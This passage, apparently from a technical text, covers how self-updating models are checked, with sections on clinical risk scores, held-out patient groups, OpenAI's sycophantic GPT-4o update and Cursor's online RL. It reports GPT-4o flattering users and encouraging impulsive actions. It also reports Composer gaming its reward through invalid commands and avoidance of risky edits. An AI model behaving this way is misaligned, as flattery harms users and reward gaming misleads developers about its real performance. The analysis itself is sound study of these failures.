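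A selector can also miss errors because it never requests labels for them. SimATTA accepts the source model's label for every confident image. WISE-ATTA selects predictions that are changing, so a steady mistake is rarely labeled. After its warm-up, CARE requests labels only for questions whose votes it has classified as unreliable. If its first network is confident about a wrong vote, CARE trains on that vote, and neither the language model nor the network receives a true label that would correct the mistake.

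Engineers could find such errors by spending part of the budget on true labels for randomly chosen confident predictions. If 5% of the votes that CARE keeps are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Most of the labels would match the model's predictions, so training on them would improve the model little. But engineers could use them to estimate how often the predictions the selector accepts are wrong, which they cannot do with the labels the selector chooses to buy.

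## Labelled checks kept out of training: clinical risk scores and deployed assistants

Bought labels change what a learner trains on. Engineers can also keep trusted labels out of training and use them only to decide whether to keep an update. This is a held-out check. If A(θ) is the accuracy of weights θ on the held-out labels and τ is the largest drop that engineers will tolerate, the rule is:

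keep θ_{t+1} if A(θ_{t+1}) ≥ A(θ_t) − τ, and otherwise go back to θ_t

The check doesn't change the update rule, so it works with any kind of training. Rejecting an update amounts to resetting the learner by one step, but the reset is triggered by a measured loss rather than a schedule. Unlike an anchor, an accurate check doesn't shrink good updates.

However, a check can only block changes. In the 60/40 example, a check that includes the question would reject the first update and leave the wrong answer at 60%. The model would not learn the right answer, because the label is not part of the training signal.

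### How a test set wears out

Suppose a team trains many versions of a classifier, each right 80% of the time. The team tests them all on the same 1,000 labelled images and keeps the one with the highest score. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.3 points in either direction, so the best score rises with the number of versions.

| Versions tested | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
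| Expected best score | 80.0% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Expected score of that version on new images | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

By using the same 1,000 test images repeatedly, the team has selected a version that was lucky on them, so its score overstates its accuracy on other images. The table assumes that the versions make independent mistakes. Successive versions of one model share most of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller than the table shows.

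More labels slow the wear. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the following number of labels is enough to keep the measured accuracy of K versions within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ:

n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of error of two points at 95% confidence, a team needs about 4,600 labels to test one version and about 10,400 to test 100 versions, provided it fixes all 100 in advance. A self-updating learner doesn't meet this condition, because each pass or fail determines which weights the next update starts from. A hundred such results can produce about 2^100 different versions, and allowing for all of them raises the requirement to about 91,000 labels in the worst case. A team can avoid collecting so many at once by replacing the test items regularly or keeping a second set for occasional use.

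The tolerance τ also lets small losses accumulate. Suppose the difference between two versions' scores varies randomly by about one point, so the team rejects only drops of more than 1.6 points. An update that truly loses half a point then passes about 87% of the time. Twenty such updates would lower the score by ten points, even if each seemed harmless when compared with the version before it. Comparing every candidate with the original model as well would reveal the decline.

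### Refitting a risk score after doctors have acted on it

A clinical risk score uses a patient's records to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, so that doctors can try to prevent it. Developers have to refit scores as populations and medical practice change. The new labels accurately record what happened to patients, but the old score influenced those outcomes.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with identical records, 50% would need emergency care without treatment and 10% would need it with treatment. The first score correctly gives their untreated risk as 50%. Doctors treat everyone whose score is above 20%, so only 100 of the patients need emergency care. A score refitted to these results gives 10%, so doctors do not treat the next 1,000 similar patients, and 500 of them need emergency care. The third version, refitted to those results, gives 50% again.

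Doctors may respond more gradually. The second row of the table assumes that they treat a share of patients equal to five-thirds of the score, so they treat half of the patients with a score of 30%.

| Score shown by each version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone above 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% | None |
| Doctors treat in proportion to the score | 50% | 17% | 39% | 24% | 34% | 30% |

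Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove a general version of this. They assume that a higher score always leads to more intervention and that nothing else changes. Each new score is then a decreasing function h of the previous one, and the two are equal at exactly one value. If the slope of h at that value is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they started exactly there. If the response is gentle enough, the scores converge. In the second row of the table, the slope is −2/3.

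Convergence is not necessarily a good result. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the same treated and untreated risks as the example above. If doctors see a score of 30%, they treat half of the patients and 30% need emergency care, so the score predicts its own effect perfectly. Showing doctors the true untreated risk of 50% would lead them to treat 83% of patients, and only 17% would need emergency care.

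The same distortion can mislead a held-out check that uses recent patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of septic shock. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs that prevent the shock, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. In a simulation, Liley and colleagues compared a crude score with a better type of model. Without interventions, the average gap between score and true risk was 0.124 for the crude score and 0.056 for the better model. When they fitted the better model to patients whose treatment had depended on the crude score, its gap from the untreated risk was 0.215. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that the better type of model was worse.

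A model's good accuracy can also be misleading. If doctors give only palliative care to patients who are predicted to do poorly, some may die who would have survived with treatment, and their deaths make the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that cause harm while their measured performance stays good. It also finds that when a deployed model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this can be a sign that it is helping.

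Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, and family doctors can see it for almost everyone in the country. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from records of about 4.8 million people. Among the 50,000 people version 4 ranked at highest risk, about 4,000 more had an emergency admission or died than among version 3's top 50,000. But doctors could already act on version 3 scores when these records were made, so version 4 may underestimate the risk of patients they helped.

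The researchers propose showing doctors the higher of the old and new scores. The old score then acts as a one-sided anchor, since the new version can raise a patient's score but not lower it. This slightly reduces accuracy. If a treatment improves and a group's untreated risk really falls, its displayed score will stay too high. The researchers could not measure how badly version 4 underrates risk, because they had no recent data from a health system without the score.

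### Withholding the score from some patients

Liley, Emerson and colleagues suggested collecting such data from a random group of patients for whom developers calculate no score. Doctors treat these patients using their ordinary judgement, and the next version of the score learns only from this group. In the example, half of the group would need emergency care if they received no other treatment, so the refitted score would stay at 50%.

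The name "hold-out set" can be confusing here because developers withhold the score from these patients but still train on their outcomes. To run a held-out check as well, they must reserve some of the group for testing. They also cannot simply use patients who were scored but not treated, since doctors probably didn't treat them because their risk looked low.

A larger group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost for N patients, with n in the hold-out group, as:

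cost(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n patients. The cost can be the number of people who become ill. If more data always help, but by less and less, there is a single best value of n. At that value, the expected loss to one more patient from going without a score equals the total benefit to everyone else from a slightly better score.

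If k₂(n) has the form c + a/n, the best size for the hold-out group is roughly √(aN/(k₁ − c)). Quadrupling the population only doubles the group, so the share of patients without a score falls. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend erring toward a larger group, because the cost can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years, with aspirin given to the 10% of women at highest estimated risk. The best hold-out group was 10,271 women, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with an expected total of 8,172 cases. A second estimation method gave a hold-out group of 13,313 women and an expected total of 8,164 cases, so the exact size matters little near the best value.

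The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm to women without a score. It gives the rate of pre-eclampsia without a score as both 2.35% and 2.2%. Depending on which is right, the hold-out group would have about 15 to 35 more cases than if its members had scores, while the other women would have about 600 to 1,200 fewer cases than if nobody had a score. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more patients, and because they say aspirin lowers the risk to 63% of its untreated level but use 37% in their calculations.

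Their theory nevertheless strongly supports hold-out groups in large populations. When the underlying risk keeps changing, the total cost of keeping an old score, or of refitting it to treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population. With a hold-out group and suitably frequent updates, the extra cost compared with a perfect score can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. The proof assumes that better scores lead directly to better outcomes, but this depends on how doctors use them.

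### Which patients can go without a score

Withholding a score may be unfair to the patients who go without it, despite the overall benefit. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, contrast SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. They consider a hold-out group defensible for SPARRA because the outcome it predicts, emergency admission within a year, is rarely an immediate danger, and doctors have much other information. They reject a hold-out group for the sepsis model, even with patients' consent, because withholding an alert could lead to a death within hours.

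This makes the method hardest to use where it could help most. A score that prevents many deaths changes outcomes so much that refitting it to treated patients introduces a large bias, but withholding it from patients also does the most harm.

Asking for consent can also bias the group, because volunteers may differ from other patients and a score fitted to them could be less accurate for everyone else. A random group avoids this bias only if patients cannot opt in or out. Chislett and colleagues suggest that choosing whole hospitals or districts at random may be a reasonable compromise, since everyone in one place then receives the same care. But the chosen places must resemble the rest of the country, and their patients would still lack a tool available elsewhere.

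A hold-out group also differs from an ordinary clinical trial. Doctors usually justify assigning treatments at random in a trial by their uncertainty about which is better. Developers withhold a risk score from the hold-out group even though they already believe it is useful, to keep it useful for later patients.

### Learning from patients whom doctors treated

Other methods are meant to recover the untreated risk without withholding scores indefinitely. Liley, Emerson and colleagues suggest recording patients' condition again after doctors intervene, or fixing in advance what doctors will do at each score. Recording again requires more detailed records than many health systems keep, while fixing the response reduces doctors' freedom and may bring the score under medical-device rules.

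A randomised trial can supply data for a check. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that developers normally test a model only on the trial's untreated group, which wastes the rest of the data. Their method also uses the treated patients, reweighting them to resemble people who would, or would not, have become ill without treatment. If the average untreated risk is 20% and a treated patient's is 40%, that patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 in the first group and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 in the second. The method combines this with a second estimate that subtracts the treatment's effect. It was more reliable than the standard test for choosing the better model, but it still needs a trial and good estimates of each patient's untreated risk and response to treatment.

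Routine changes in policy can sometimes replace deliberate randomisation. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% risk, who would be assigned treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Comparing similar patients under the two rules estimates the effect of assigning treatment. This differs from the effect of the treatment itself because patients do not always receive the treatment they are assigned.

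Developers can also test in advance whether predictions change outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. If the two possible predictions lead to bad outcomes in 30% and 10% of cases, their formula requires about 31 cases per group. For rates of 11% and 10%, it requires about 7,200, so small effects can go unnoticed. Giving patients random predictions also raises at least as many ethical problems as giving them none.

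In lending, a refused applicant has no chance to repay, so the lender has no outcome to learn from. In a simulated market where the model also influenced repayment, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) tested several ways to handle this. Retraining only on accepted applicants was among the worst, while a more robust method did nearly as well as retraining on every applicant's outcome.

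### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that a held-out check can fail even when its data are new. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

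OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the update in more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no experiment that separated their effects.

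Before the release, the model went through several kinds of checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work had not become part of the release process. The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

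The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people rate flattery more highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the higher ratings it then gets in the trial look like an improvement. A larger trial would only have measured this preference more precisely. This is another case of over-optimising a learned reward, with the same faulty measure used for both training and testing.

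Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked as a full reset, which was possible because the company still had a version it trusted, but it also removed whatever was useful in the update.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a poor personality block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. The commitment to act on testers' judgement addresses the failure most directly, because that judgement was the only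 check that had detected anything wrong.

### Cursor's retraining on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), from September 2025, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

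0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when its estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer unwanted interruptions.

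When a programmer accepts code, their acceptance is fresh ground truth about what they wanted at that moment, but the code can still have a hidden bug. The account doesn't mention a held-out check between updates.

Its 2026 successor does have one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains Composer, a model that can edit files and run commands. Each cycle turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs the new version through a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench. The company releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison run with users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that remained in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

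Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

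A gradual decline like this can pass a test that compares each version only with the last. If each version made 1% fewer edits than the one before, and a new version came out every five hours, the editing rate would halve in about two weeks. Cursor does not report how much the rate fell per version, but the episode shows why it is useful to track behaviour over many updates.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when wrong. The GPT-4o update suggests it is less true of personal advice, where people may like an answer that harms them and never learn of the harm.

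### Delays, outdated labels and untested faults

A check delays every update until its labels are ready. SPARRA predicts admissions over a year, so testing a new version on new patients takes at least that long. This delay may do little harm for SPARRA. Liley, Bohner and colleagues fitted a model to 2014 data, used it to make new predictions up to 2017, and found no significant loss of accuracy. For Composer, a week of human review would last about as long as 34 training cycles. Its developers also want each update to learn from the current version's behaviour, because older data make training harder and over-optimisation more likely.

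Old labels can also block useful learning. If the right answer has changed for 10% of a test's items since people labelled them, a model that learns all the changes will lose up to ten points on that test. A check that tolerates a two-point drop will then reject it. The fixed test therefore anchors the model to the answers that were right when the items were labelled. New labels solve this problem, but each new set costs more money, and a patient hold-out group also requires leaving another set of people without a risk score.

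*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that a model can improve on average over several years and still be worse for some groups of patients or at some times. For example, if accuracy rises by one point for 95% of patients and falls by ten points for the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.45 points. Developers can test each group separately, but only if they think to define the group and have enough labelled cases from it.

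Rare faults are harder still to find. If a fault affects one answer in 10,000, a test of 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of including it. In a product with 500 million weekly users, the same fault would reach 50,000 people a week even if each user received only one answer. Even when a test includes the fault, the person or program grading the answers has to recognise it.
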